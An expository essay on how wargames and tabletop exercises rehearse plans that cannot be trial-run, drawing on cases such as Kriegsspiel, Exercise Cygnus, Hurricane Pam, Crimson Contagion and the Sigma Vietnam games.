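# Wargames and tabletop exercises as rehearsals of plans that cannot be trial-run

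## Plans that can be carried out only once, and what a game puts in their place

A wargame is a simulated conflict or competition in which the decisions of people on opposing sides change what happens next. A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which officials talk through how they would carry out a plan as a scenario unfolds, usually with no live opponent. Armed forces have used wargames since the early nineteenth century to train officers and examine plans, and emergency services, ministries and companies now run games and exercises of their own. Organisations will carry out many of these plans only once, if ever, such as plans for an invasion, the response to a pandemic, or a national strategy for a crisis. Planners cannot try out such a plan beforehand, so they have people act it out instead. In a wargame, one group carries out the plan, another tries to defeat it, and a third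 decides the results.

### Why there is no trial run

An army cannot try out a landing on a hostile coast without starting a war. If the landing fails, the commander cannot undo the losses and try the second-best plan. The defender also learns which beaches the attacker prefers and will mine them before the next attempt. Even if the landing succeeds, planners learn mainly about the conditions of that week, because the same weather, allies, stocks and commanders will not come together again. Most of this also holds for a pandemic, though it has no thinking enemy behind it. A health ministry cannot release a virus to time its own response, and the next virus will spread differently from the last.

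Unlike a campaign planner, a bridge designer can load a girder until it breaks and rely on the result for another girder of the same steel, because testing the first does not change how the second behaves. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, written when he chaired the Wargaming Department at the US Naval War College, makes the related point that engineers can place very high confidence in the calculations for a bridge if they combine accepted formulae, accurate measurements and materials of the predicted quality, whereas officers planning a campaign have nothing comparable.

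Rubel takes his explanation from John Hanley, who in a 1991 dissertation ranked problems by what is unknown in them. In the simplest kind, everything is known and engineering suffices. In the next, the unknowns follow known statistics, such as the chance that a submarine is in a given patch of ocean, or the spread of results when two forces exchange fire. In a harder kind, which Hanley calls strategic indeterminacy, the outcome depends on the independent choices of two or more players. The hardest kind is structural indeterminacy, where planners understand important elements so poorly that they cannot state the problem in any of the simpler forms. Rubel puts warfare in general in this last class, and concludes that officers have to use wargames because no better-defined tool fits such an ill-defined problem.

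An invasion plan, like a bridge, has parts, and a staff can test many of them. It can time the loading of a landing ship or fire a missile at an old hull. The US Navy did a good deal of this between the world wars. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), live tests of the accuracy of air attack, and figures for the supplies that the fleet used on manoeuvres, helped the Naval War College to improve the rules of its games. But testing the parts separately cannot show whether they will work together when an enemy is trying to disrupt them.

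### Two questions that separate the formats

People use "wargame", "exercise" and "simulation" loosely, so it helps to ask whether participants make decisions during an event and whether an opponent reacts to those decisions.

| Format | Do people decide? | Does an opponent react? |
|---|---|---|
| Wargame | Yes, and events follow from their choices | Yes |
| Tabletop exercise | Yes, in discussion | Usually not |
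| Field exercise, with real people and equipment on the move | Yes, though often within set procedures | Sometimes |
| Experiment, a trial repeated with one condition changed | Sometimes | Only in ways the experimenter controls |
| Computer simulation | No, once it is running | Only as its programmers have provided |

The last row is the one most often confused with the first. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* says that human players must make the decisions in a wargame; if an automated system makes them, the handbook calls it computer- or simulation-assisted analysis. Rubel agrees that a program may help the players but is not a wargame by itself. He also denies that wargames are experiments, chiefly because they leave out so much of real war and most take place only once. He makes an exception for games about how a headquarters passes orders and reports, because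 the staff really are communicating even if the ships are imaginary, and researchers who run a simple game of this kind many times get proper statistics from it.

Tabletop exercises have no opponent who reacts to the players. In the basic version described in *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the scenario stays constant and the players work through a list of problems. In a more advanced version, a facilitator introduces prewritten messages, called injects, that change the scenario. An inject may surprise the players, and a good facilitator will incorporate their decisions into the scenario, but nobody in the room is trying to turn those decisions against them.

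Field exercises usually reproduce the physical detail of the real event more closely than games do, but they often give players less of the freedom they would have in it. In a full-scale exercise, as described in the American civil doctrine *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), several agencies may send out real crews and vehicles, but a master list of scenario events drives what the players do. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, evaluators at an exercise mostly look at how well participants follow their training, orders and procedures, whereas a wargame encourages players to decide for themselves.

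The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that there is no single agreed definition of wargaming. It counts the US fleet's interwar manoeuvres as "live wargames", but the definition that Rubel adopts from the wargame designer Peter Perla excludes the activities of actual forces. DEWH, a British defence wargaming team, treats its work as a spectrum from facilitated discussion through the tabletop exercise to the full adversarial wargame. NATO's handbook accepts scripted injects as a substitute for an active adversary. That may be enough for teaching, but it gives up the main advantage when the aim is to test a plan against an enemy. Rubel sets a stricter minimum and does not count an event as a wargame if it yields only a record of what participants said. Insiders call such an event a BOGSAT, short for "bunch of guys sitting around a table".

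### One turn of a blockade

The players who carry out the plan are the Blue team. The Red team acts as the opponent and tries to defeat the plan; in US exercises it goes by the name of opposing force, or OPFOR. A control team, or white cell, runs the game, feeds in injects and may overrule play. It usually also takes care of adjudication, which means deciding what results from the players' moves, whether by judgement, by fixed rules or by some mixture. (The colours vary. In the British handbook "white" stands for diplomats, aid organisations and the like, and a "red team" is a group of critics who challenge a plan's assumptions, while the opposing players form a "red cell".)

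An invented example shows how these teams work on a plan. Blue intends to use ten frigates to blockade a state that imports its fuel by sea. Two of them guard the supply ship from which all ten refuel. The other eight wait outside the main port, where each can stop and search two merchant ships a day. About twelve ships arrive on an ordinary day, so a capacity of sixteen searches appears to leave a comfortable margin.

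Blue acts first. It puts the frigates on station and announces that it will search every vessel bound for the port.

Red responds but leaves the frigates alone. It asks shipping agents to hold incoming vessels at a neutral anchorage for two days, then send them on with the third day's arrivals, so that thirty-six ships arrive in one morning. The control team judges that the agents would agree. Blue searches sixteen ships while twenty wait, including several that fly the flags of governments whose goodwill Blue needs.

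In its counteraction, Blue can let ships through unsearched, keep neutral crews at sea, or find more search parties. The Blue commander reassigns the two frigates guarding the supply ship, which allows four more searches and leaves sixteen ships in the queue. Red opens the next turn by sending a submarine after the unguarded supply ship.

Every page of the written plan was right. The planner had compared sixteen with twelve on the page about searches and provided two escorts on the page about supply. But the planner had treated the rate of arrivals as a fact about trade, when Red could choose it, and had not noted that the escorts were also the only reserve. A careful reader might have spotted this, but would have had less reason to look for it than the players did. The Red players wanted the blockade to fail, and the Blue players had to find two more frigates by noon.

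Military staffs use the same cycle to compare courses of action, which are candidate ways of carrying out a mission, each detailed enough to weigh against the others. The Marine Corps Association's *What if…?* describes testing each course against an enemy with a will of its own, played by a red cell or the intelligence section. *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, published by the American naval affairs forum CIMSEC, describes a Blue team that had gathered the largest seaborne assault force since Okinawa in 1945. Everything seemed on track until Red responded with an approach to war designed with Blue in mind.

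### From the Kriegsspiel to Newport

The arrangement of two opponents and an umpire is about two hundred years old. Earlier inventors had added terrain and extra rules to chess; Johann Hellwig's war chess is the best-known example. Bae (2022), in *Forging Wargamers*, dates professional wargaming from the Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame") of Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son, because it set out to simulate warfare, while war chess only resembled it. General von Müffling, Chief of the Prussian General Staff, saw a demonstration in 1824 and is supposed to have exclaimed, "This is not a game! This is training for war!" He recommended it to the whole army. The classic form uses three tables, one for each side and one for the umpires, and each side learns only what the umpires think it would know.

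Other armies soon copied the Prussians. In the United States, the method took hold at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, through the work of William McCarty Little, a naval lieutenant whom poor eyesight had forced out of active service. According to *Trends in Modern War Gaming*, he began as an unpaid volunteer at the college, joined the faculty in 1887, developed two-sided gaming there and served until 1915. In a 1912 article, he wrote that the method's power came from "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room", ready to profit from every mistake.

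### Finding a flaw and certifying a plan

The blockade game gives Blue's staff findings they can check without trusting the game. They can confirm by arithmetic that thirty-six is more than sixteen, and they can ask someone who knows the shipping trade whether agents would hold their vessels for Red. The umpire guessed that the submarine would hit the supply ship, but even if the staff reject that guess, their plan still gives two frigates two jobs.

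In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson of the British Army ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France, with detailed planning done in real time. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British force across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 transports were in service by the tenth day and the crossing took 34 days, by which time Germany had won. Officials could confirm the shortage by counting ships, and they reworked the mobilisation and transport plans. The UK Ministry of Defence's account of the game also lists the Entente Cordiale with France among its results, which is wrong because the two governments had signed that agreement in April 1904. This error does not affect the evidence of a shipping shortage.

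A defeat in a game is a reason to investigate a plan, but it does not show that the plan is flawed until somebody has traced the cause and found that it holds outside the game. Rubel warns of "game artifacts", errors of the game itself, as when an umpire reads a result from the wrong weapons table. He also notes that players take risks that they would not take with real lives.

A game that Blue wins gives the staff no such lead. Red may have found no answer because none exists, or because it ran out of time, lacked imagination, or wanted a weapon that the rules left out. Rubel therefore thinks that games in which umpires decide freely are useful for finding defects in plans but cannot show who would win. The UK Ministry of Defence holds that a game can show that an outcome is plausible, but never that it is probable. NATO Allied Command Transformation says that wargames are not validation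 tools by themselves.

American civil doctrine sounds more confident. Both FEMA and the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* list validating plans among the uses of tabletop exercises and games. Part of the disagreement is over what "validate" means. An emergency planner who wants to validate a plan often wants to know whether the agencies understand their parts in it, and a discussion can settle that. Rubel mentions a state emergency agency which learnt in a homeland security game that it had to request federal help formally and could not assume it would arrive. But if validating a plan means showing that it will work, a tabletop exercise in which nobody noticed a gap is weaker support than a wargame that Blue won, because nobody in the exercise was playing an enemy and looking for gaps.

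Even a large number of games can leave a flaw in a plan undiscovered. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, told the Naval War College in 1950 that so many people had played out the war with Japan there, in so many ways, that nothing in it came as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks towards the end. He was complimenting his hosts, so the remark is not precise evidence. How much a run of games without a defeat should raise confidence in a plan depends on how likely each game was to expose a flaw. If Nimitz was right, that chance seems to have been close to zero for pilots who would deliberately crash into ships, and the players had no way of knowing this.

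## Turning a plan into a scenario: assumptions, decision points and injects

A game's chance of exposing a flaw in a plan depends heavily on how its designers prepare it. A national plan can run to hundreds of pages, while a game seldom lasts more than a few days, so the designers choose part of the plan for players to act out and present the rest as fact. A weakness in the part presented as fact will probably not come up, however well the players do.

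### From the plan to the opening situation

The designers and the sponsor first need to agree on what they want to learn from the game. In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016), Elizabeth Bartels, a wargame researcher at the American institute RAND, explains that a broad question tends to produce topics for later study, while a focused one produces more specific hypotheses. Her rule of thumb for sponsors is that a wargame is not the best approach if they want a number for an answer.

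An invented city of 300,000 people plans to give every resident a course of antibiotics within 48 hours of an order from the mayor. It would open 20 centres round the clock, each serving 400 people an hour. Together they would serve 8,000 people an hour and finish in 37.5 hours, about ten hours before the deadline. A game could help the city find out what might stop it from finishing in time.

The designers then go through the plan and write down what has to be true for each step to work. The tablets must be in the centres when the doors open, and the neighbouring city must send the crews it promised for five of the centres. Residents must arrive at a steady rate, and staff must work as fast on the second night as on the first morning. Planners often leave such conditions unwritten because they seem obvious or because another department handles them.

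A clerk can check some of these conditions by ringing the warehouse to ask how long the lorries take. Players are more useful at the decision points, where somebody has to choose with incomplete information and a late or wrong choice could make the plan fail. The mayor must decide whether to open the centres on a doctor's suspicion or wait a day for the laboratory result. A centre manager with a long queue must decide whether to skip the medical questions, which would move people through faster but might harm those with allergies.

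The designers choose a scenario only after identifying those decisions, and they work backwards from them. If they want to examine the mayor's choice, the game must start before the laboratory reports its results. If they want to put pressure on the managers, they can prepare an inject in which a radio station announces that one centre has run out of tablets. Each inject should bear on a decision, since otherwise it only keeps people busy.

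Game designers also have to decide how severe the scenario should be. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) faults the government's 2011 influenza strategy for preparing the country to manage only one outcome. It recommends that planners start from a range of characteristics a pathogen might have, use them to build scenarios of varying severity, and set out the possible responses with their side effects. Designers can apply this advice on a small scale by taking the same players through a mild version of events and then a severe one.

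### What the designers leave out

Bartels recommends leaving out whatever matters less to the problem, so that details do not overwhelm the players. But the designers have to judge what matters less before they have learned anything from the game. In the antibiotics example, four reasonable simplifications would each hide a flaw.

| Left out | What the designers tell the players | What would happen otherwise |
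|---|---|---|
| Supply | Every centre has its tablets at the start | Lorries take 14 hours to arrive, so the last resident is served after 51.5 hours |
| Allies | The neighbouring city sends its crews | It keeps them for its own residents, and the remaining 15 centres need 50 hours |
| Public reaction | Residents arrive evenly | Half the city comes in the first six hours, and 102,000 people are left queuing |
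| Elapsed time | Play covers one afternoon | After 12 hours tired staff serve 250 people an hour each centre, and the work takes almost 53 hours |

Players who receive all four assurances will finish with ten hours to spare and report that the plan works. The record of their game won't show the problem, because nobody had a reason to ask about it. The designers can limit the damage by listing what they left out and having someone check each omission by other means.

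Something similar happened in Exercise Cygnus, a British rehearsal for an influenza pandemic in October 2016. According to Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the official account of the exercise, players heard in the opening briefing that the armed forces were coping and that departments could ask them for support in the usual way. Ministers and officials then looked to the military for drivers, health workers, field hospitals, stand-in prison officers and help with public order. The evaluators pointed out only afterwards that soldiers live close together and might fall ill in large numbers too.

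The designers of Cygnus also supplied the scientific advice in advance instead of having the government's scientific committee meet during play, so officials could learn little about how ministers would cope with advice that arrived late or changed from day to day. The scenario did not cover how the public might react to a pandemic on this scale. Players discussed mass burials and rationing hospital treatment, but Public Health England found no evidence that some of their key decisions took the likely public response into account.

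Designers who work closely with the people who wrote a plan may share their blind spots. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry therefore wants experts from outside government to challenge the design of pandemic exercises and ask "what if" questions. It calls these experts a red team, in the British sense of a group of critics. They would question the scenario before play starts, whereas opposing players can attack only what the scenario includes.

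### A tabletop exercise from briefing to follow-up

In a typical tabletop exercise, a facilitator opens with a situation briefing that covers the date in the scenario, what has happened and what nobody yet knows. The players from each agency then work out what they would do, under which plan and on whose authority. When they report back to the room, the facilitator looks for answers that conflict, such as two agencies counting on the same ambulances. The facilitator then uses an inject to move events on, and the agencies discuss the new situation.

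Exercise Cygnet, held in Westminster on 2 August 2016 to prepare health and care officials for Cygnus, followed much the same pattern. The players started in the fourth week of the outbreak, when there was too little data to predict its course. In the morning, each organisation met separately to consider a moderate pandemic and write a briefing, then sent representatives to a joint board. They then did the same for a severe pandemic. Every organisation had a plan for both cases, but the plans lacked detail on how staff would carry them out. For example, the board asked Public Health England to list the steps for producing data about the disease and how long each would take.

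Larger exercises keep the injects but move people out of the conference room. Cygnus was a command post exercise, in which participants stayed at their usual workplaces and dealt with each other by telephone, email and scheduled meetings. The organisers worked from a master events list, but they also wrote some injects during play in response to what participants did. (A control team can also use injects to steer a game towards the result it wants.)

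Eight of the organisers' staff played journalists, who rang press officers and published stories on a mock news site. They exposed a conflict between official messages that a discussion might have missed. NHS England had announced that it was suspending all planned surgery because hospitals were about to fill up, while Public Health England was still repeating its original advice. When a mock journalist accused health chiefs of "dangerous naivety" in a story, Public Health England answered with the same lines. Each message was defensible, but a reader who saw both could easily have concluded that someone was hiding the truth. A focus group that later looked at some of the messages raised that possibility.

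After play, participants say what went wrong while they still remember it. The Cygnus controllers held a "hot" debrief immediately and a "cold" one within ten days, and evaluators in the participating organisations compared people's actions with the objectives. The exercise team then compiled the material into a report, which it completed in July 2017, nine months after the exercise.

The report changes nothing until somebody takes on the work, so each finding needs a person responsible for it, a deadline, and a superior who will ask about it when the deadline passes. Public Health England suggested only that "the appropriate organisations" review the lessons to see whether further action was needed, though it named departments for many of the lessons.

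### Hurricane Pam and Katrina

In July 2004 FEMA and the state of Louisiana brought together officials from about fifty federal, state, local and volunteer organisations in Baton Rouge for five days of planning around a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam. The storm had sustained winds of 120 miles an hour and sent water over the levees into New Orleans. The planners projected more than 60,000 deaths. Participants worked in groups on the aftermath and drafted action plans for search and rescue, shelters, medical care, debris and schools.

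Hurricane Katrina came ashore on 29 August 2005, thirteen months after the Pam exercise. It killed far fewer people than the planners had projected, and much of the water came through failed floodwalls, whereas in Pam it had flowed over the top. The scenario was otherwise close. Most of New Orleans flooded, and tens of thousands of people were stranded, many without cars. *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006), the US Senate homeland security committee's review of the response, found that the planning begun with Pam was still incomplete when the storm struck. The officials who took part had foreseen the main danger, so finishing that planning would probably have helped them more than a better scenario.

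### Cygnus, Alice and Covid-19

The British government had more than three years between Exercise Cygnus and Covid-19. Over 950 people took part in the exercise, including ministers, officials from the Department of Health and twelve other departments, and staff from the devolved governments, the NHS, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which bring together an area's emergency services, councils and health bodies. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, with vaccine on order but not yet delivered. It assumed that up to half the population could be affected and that between 200,000 and 400,000 people could die.

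Public Health England concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The NHS intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but nobody could say how much room the sector had, because private firms ran much of it. Some organisations had no written plan and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 swine flu. Local coordinating groups used at least three sets of figures, all derived from the same data. But Public Health England also described the command structure as a sound basis for a response and the planning system as robust, which a busy minister could have found reassuring.

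Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he had felt reassured because a body with resources, the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, was dealing with the findings from Cygnus. The board, set up in March 2017, completed a draft emergency bill and some work on managing excess deaths. But the inquiry found that it did not meet for a year from November 2018, and that the ministerial committee above it did not meet after February 2017. In feedback on Cygnus, 93 per cent of participants had agreed that the exercise raised important issues, but 14 of its 22 lessons were still incomplete in June 2020.

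Several witnesses blamed Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic work. Two former ministers, Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove, also saw benefits in it. It had brought in about 15,000 extra staff, whom the government could redeploy when Covid-19 arrived, and officials had learnt more about the supply of medicines. Yellowhammer does not explain the earlier delays, however. The board was supposed to finish its work in 2018, and by August 2017 the official in charge of civil contingencies was already warning that the programme lacked resources.

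Neglect was one failure, but Cygnus had also rehearsed the wrong problem. The UK government's *Annex A*, a note on the exercise, confirms that Cygnus was not meant to cover other kinds of pandemic or to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission. The scenario began when the virus was already everywhere, and players had to cope with the sick and the dead. In early 2020 ministers faced a coronavirus that they might still have contained, and had to decide about testing, tracing, quarantine and borders. No exercise in any of the UK's four nations had covered mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Officials had believed that a country "ready for flu" would be "ready for anything", but they virtually abandoned their influenza strategy when Covid-19 came.

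Even if officials had completed all 22 lessons, they would have improved the country's care homes and mortuaries but still had no tracing system. Other officials had already rehearsed a more suitable scenario, so the choice of scenario does not seem to fully explain that gap. In February 2016, Exercise Alice dealt with an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. The simulated outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases, with 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its own outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise ended with a list of twelve actions, including a test that laboratories could scale up, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

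The Department of Health was responsible for allocating those actions but never did. Nobody completed the paper on South Korea or the planning for quarantine. Local government could not take up the work either, because its national association did not learn that Alice had taken place until 2022. The association obtained the Cygnus report only after another body went to court in 2020. A submission to ministers, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), records that departments had refused every request for the Cygnus report up to that point, including those made under freedom of information law and by Parliament.

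British officials did sometimes act on an exercise. In March 2015 they tested how four hospital centres would cope with several Ebola patients at once, and found serious problems. NHS England soon had a programme for dangerous infectious diseases, and it commissioned four more centres, with two beds each, for airborne ones. The programme suited the outbreak that officials had imagined, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry counts it as a success for small outbreaks. But the Inquiry also notes that nobody adequately considered whether the country could handle a pandemic of the same kind of disease.

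The Inquiry believes that the UK would have been far better prepared if it had acted on its exercises. That seems right for quarantine and social care, where participants had identified the need and officials left the work unfinished. It is harder to say how many lives this would have saved, and the Inquiry knew in hindsight which of the many warnings would matter. But testing, tracing, isolation, border controls and the capacity of hospitals and care homes came up repeatedly in exercises between 2003 and 2016, so its investigators did not have to pick one neglected warning out of hundreds.

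### Crimson Contagion

From 13 to 16 August 2019, months before Covid-19, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) led a similar exercise with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, 74 local health bodies, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a scenario in which tourists carry a new strain of influenza out of China and doctors in Chicago detect the first American case. Play began 47 days after that case. Forecasters in the scenario expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

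The players' main difficulty was that HHS was in charge but could not assign tasks to other departments and had no money to pay them for their help. HHS and FEMA kept information on separate computer systems, and each sent its own briefings to the White House. States did not know how to ask for supplies. HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion as soon as a new pandemic strain was identified. It also warned that the country could not make enough masks, syringes, drugs or vaccines, and could not import them once other countries wanted them too.

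The designers were too optimistic in one important way. Their virus responded to an existing class of antiviral drugs, and the government already held a vaccine that did not match the virus but could serve as a first dose. The government had neither advantage against Covid-19, so findings that relied on those stocks, such as how to distribute the vaccine, were of limited use in early 2020. But whichever virus arrived, HHS would have lacked money and authority, and hospitals would have needed masks. Before a real event, a staff can test any finding by asking whether it would still hold if the scenario's details were wrong.

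HuffPost, citing an investigation by *The New York Times*, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. The criticism is fair up to a point, but the administration had little time. The covering letter to the after-action report is dated 9 December 2019, and HHS released the report internally in January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first case of Covid-19. A few weeks was not enough time for a department to build a mask industry. But some of the problems were not new. HHS had designed the series of exercises around lessons from the 2009 influenza pandemic, Ebola and Zika, and participants in earlier events had already been confused about which laws applied.

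One such law was the Stafford Act, which gives FEMA access to disaster funds. Players in August could not agree on whether it covered a pandemic. On 13 March 2020 President Trump declared a nationwide emergency under the act, and within a week FEMA had taken over coordination of the response from HHS. The exercise had raised both issues seven months earlier, but the government settled them only during the pandemic.

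### Exercise Pegasus

In the autumn of 2025, the British health department led Exercise Pegasus, a pandemic simulation involving thousands of people. In the parliamentary record republished by Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister described it as the largest in UK history, with every government department, the devolved governments and local resilience forums due to take part.

The exercise started its players at an earlier stage of the outbreak than Cygnus had. The three main days, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, dealt in turn with the emergence of the disease, attempts to contain it, and efforts to limit its effects. The disease was a new enterovirus from a fictional island rather than influenza, according to a statement to Parliament, also on Parallel Parliament (2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis and a form of paralysis. Ministers expect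 the lessons to apply to a range of diseases. Lessons about who takes decisions probably will, but those that depend on how this virus spreads or whom it harms are less likely to, because the players dealt with only one disease.

In January 2026, ministers said that interim findings from Pegasus would go into a new pandemic strategy, that a fourth phase of the exercise in the summer would cover recovery, and that a report would follow in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). *Pandemic Preparedness strategy published* (2026), a notice from the ADPH, the association of British public health directors, dates the strategy to 25 March 2026. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* replaces the 2011 influenza strategy and builds on early findings from Pegasus. It gives winter 2026 as the date for the full findings.

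The UK Covid-19 Inquiry had recommended publishing a report within three months of any such exercise and an action plan, setting out who will do what, within six. Live play in the first three phases ended in early November 2025, which would make the report due in February 2026 and the action plan in May. If the government counts from the recovery phase instead, a winter report will still be late, but by much less. The departments that took part can start work on their own weaknesses immediately, while councils, care homes and others outside the exercise have to wait about a year to see the full findings.

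## The players: an opposing team free to attack the plan

The officials in Cygnus and Pegasus faced a virus and had no opponent. Designers who want to test a plan against an enemy need people to play that enemy, and what the designers learn depends on who those players are and how much freedom the players have.

### What an opponent finds that a checklist misses

Many flaws in a plan involve two steps at once, so a careful planner who checks each step separately can miss them. A plan with 20 steps has 190 pairs of steps, and few planners would check them all. The invented blockade failed because Red made Blue choose between searching merchant ships and guarding its supply ship. The Red players found this conflict without examining every pair. They looked for whatever would hurt Blue most, made a move, and used Blue's reaction to choose the next one.

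Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote on nuclear strategy and ran crisis games in the 1950s and 1960s, gave a more general reason for using an opponent. He wrote that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can draw up "a list of the things that would never occur to him". The economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) traces the remark to his essay "The Role of War Games and Exercises", in *Managing Nuclear Operations* (1987). Schelling granted that games have other attractions, such as making people think faster and remember more, but he thought ordinary analysis could in principle produce the same insights. He believed only a game could confront players with things they would never have thought of.

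Schelling called his remark an impossibility theorem, and it is true of any one person. But it doesn't prove that planners need a game, because a colleague who merely reads the plan may also think of something its author missed. It also doesn't guarantee that a second person will help much, since the two may have the same blind spots.

Suppose there are 20 ways to attack a plan and its author has thought of 14. A Red player who also knows 14, but learnt them independently, will on average find about four of the six that the author missed. One from the same staff college as the author, who overlooks five of the same six, will find only one.

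Red can still be useful if it shares Blue's training. Two chess players from the same club, with the same teacher and the same books, regularly beat each other, because each has to deal with positions that the other created. But both will probably overlook anything that their profession does not regard as a move, as the players at Newport did with the kamikaze attacks. (The same doubt arises when a language model plays Red against a plan that a similar model wrote.)

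### What Red needs

Red has to know the real adversary's aims and habits as well as its weapons. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game about a war with the Soviet Union, the Red team had a written strategic plan that covered Soviet national goals, four laws of war from Soviet doctrine, and 14 principles, such as avoiding a war on two fronts and using peace talks to regroup. Players without this knowledge fall back on what they would do themselves. If the Red players in the blockade had known about warships but nothing about merchant shipping, they might have attacked ten frigates with a few patrol boats, lost every boat, and left Blue's plan looking sound.

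The Red team also needs time, both before and during the game. Blue's staff may have worked on the plan for months, and a Red team that first sees the scenario on the morning of the game can do little except react. It won't prepare a deception that takes three turns to work. In April 1964 the Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency ran a four-day game about Vietnam which, according to the agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, consisted of two moves. Red can pursue a strategy of attrition in so few moves only if the control team lets months of game time pass between them.

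Red's intentions should stay secret from Blue. If a Blue officer hears over lunch that ships are gathering at a neutral anchorage, Blue will bring in its reserves a day early, and the staff will credit the plan with a success that came from the leak. Designers also have to decide how much Red may know about Blue. A Red team that has read the whole plan will find more flaws in it, but the staff cannot conclude that a real enemy would have found the same ones.

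Plans usually contain assumptions about the enemy, for example that it will ask for terms after a month of bombing. If Red has no authority to reject these assumptions, Blue is in effect playing both sides. Even without a formal rule, rank can restrain Red, since a major may hesitate to wreck a general's plan. Schelling thought role-playing offered some protection, because people who play a Russian leader or a terrorist can attack their own government's policies with little risk to themselves. The control team can still take away Red's freedom during play. Paul Van Riper, who led Red in the US exercise Millennium Challenge 2002, complained that this happened to him.

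Finally, Red needs a reason to win. Players who think they are there to give Blue practice tend to stop at the first plausible move. War on the Rocks recounts that the Red players in a 1962 game about Vietnam, by contrast, explained afterwards that "our objective was to win even though it might take years", whereas Blue seemed to want only to avoid losing. But winning has to mean getting what the real adversary wants. If the designers score Red on the number of Blue ships it sinks, its players may sacrifice cities that a real government would give up almost anything to protect.

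### Mirror-imaging

Red can have accurate lists of the adversary's weapons and still mirror-image, which means playing the adversary as if it thought like Blue. An American officer who plays a foreign general may know exactly how many tanks the general has, but he is likely to use his own standard to decide when losses are too heavy to continue.

The American case for bombing North Vietnam relied on a judgement of this kind. Its supporters expected each raid to add to the damage until the government in Hanoi decided the war was no longer worth fighting. But Hanoi's leaders had already fought France for eight years and were determined to unify the country. A mirror-imaging Red team would have given in at about the point Washington would have, and Blue's staff would have concluded that the plan worked.

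The harm from mirror-imaging depends on what the plan needs from the enemy. If Red notices that a supply ship has no escort, that weakness is real even if Red doesn't reason as the enemy would. But if Blue's success depends on the enemy losing heart or believing a message, a Red team that reasons like Blue spoils the test. Games about threats and coercion therefore need specialists on the other country more than games about moving tanks do.

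Players can also make the adversary too alien. Red's principles in Proud Prophet included spreading terror ahead of an advance so that people would greet their conquerors with relief. A team that follows such a list may play a patient conqueror and forget that the adversary's leaders could be frightened. In 1983 Soviet leaders feared an American attack more than the players realised. Designers can guard against both mistakes by asking Red's specialists, before each major move, for evidence that this government would make it. If the specialists disagree, the game is worth replaying with another Red team.

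### Who should play Blue

The people who wrote the plan know it best and can start repairing it the morning after the exercise. But they also know what they meant. If the text omits who releases the reserve, they will fill that in from memory, and nobody will notice that the officers who have to use the plan wouldn't know. The writers may also defend a bad plan because it is theirs.

When the officials who would carry out the plan play in the game, they show what the people in charge would really do, which the plan's authors cannot. A minister may refuse to give an order that the plan assumes. But these officials seldom have a week to spare, and they have reputations to protect. Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, worried about a "fishbowl effect" in which players decide badly because they fear exposure and embarrassment. He agreed to play in Proud Prophet only if his participation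 and that of the country's most senior military officer stayed secret.

Stand-ins have more time than the senior officials they replace, and less to lose. They also have to follow the plan as written, so they run into its gaps. In July 1965 officers from lieutenant colonel to major general, with civilians of similar standing, played another of the Pentagon's Vietnam games for a week. Their superiors then watched a video summary and discussed it, according to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report*. The agency ran games for senior or cabinet-level players only three or four times a year, so this was an efficient way to reach them. But a superior who only watches has not made the decisions that led to the defeat, and can easily believe he would have made better ones.

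A staff that can run two games could use stand-ins in the first to find gaps in the written plan. It could then bring in the real officials for a shorter game about the few decisions that caused the most trouble.

### Sigma II-64 and the bombing of North Vietnam

The Pentagon's series of Vietnam games was code-named Sigma. The players had no maps or dice. According to the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, they sat in teams that represented the decision-makers of different countries. In Sigma I-64, played in April 1964, the Blue team represented the United States and South Vietnam. Red represented North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, and Yellow represented China. Each team had about 15 players from the government, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Sigma II-64 followed in September without the Yellow team.

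While President Lyndon Johnson's advisers were deciding whether to bomb North Vietnam, the players tried it in the games. Throughout the series, according to War on the Rocks, Blue used air campaigns against North Vietnam and, to some extent, Laos and Cambodia, hoping to force the North to submit. In Sigma II-64, Red accepted the damage and sent more men and supplies south. North Vietnam had little industry to lose, and the guerrillas needed few supplies from outside, so Blue could destroy most of what was worth bombing without ending the war. The games pointed to a long and bloody conflict, as had the first one in 1962, whose lesson was that American troops, once sent in, "will be there for some time".

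Sustained bombing began in March 1965, and Marines landed at Da Nang the same month. According to the Hoover Institution, the games had correctly predicted both dates. The war went on for another ten years. Two decades after the game, Kempster (1985) described it in the *Los Angeles Times* article *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*.

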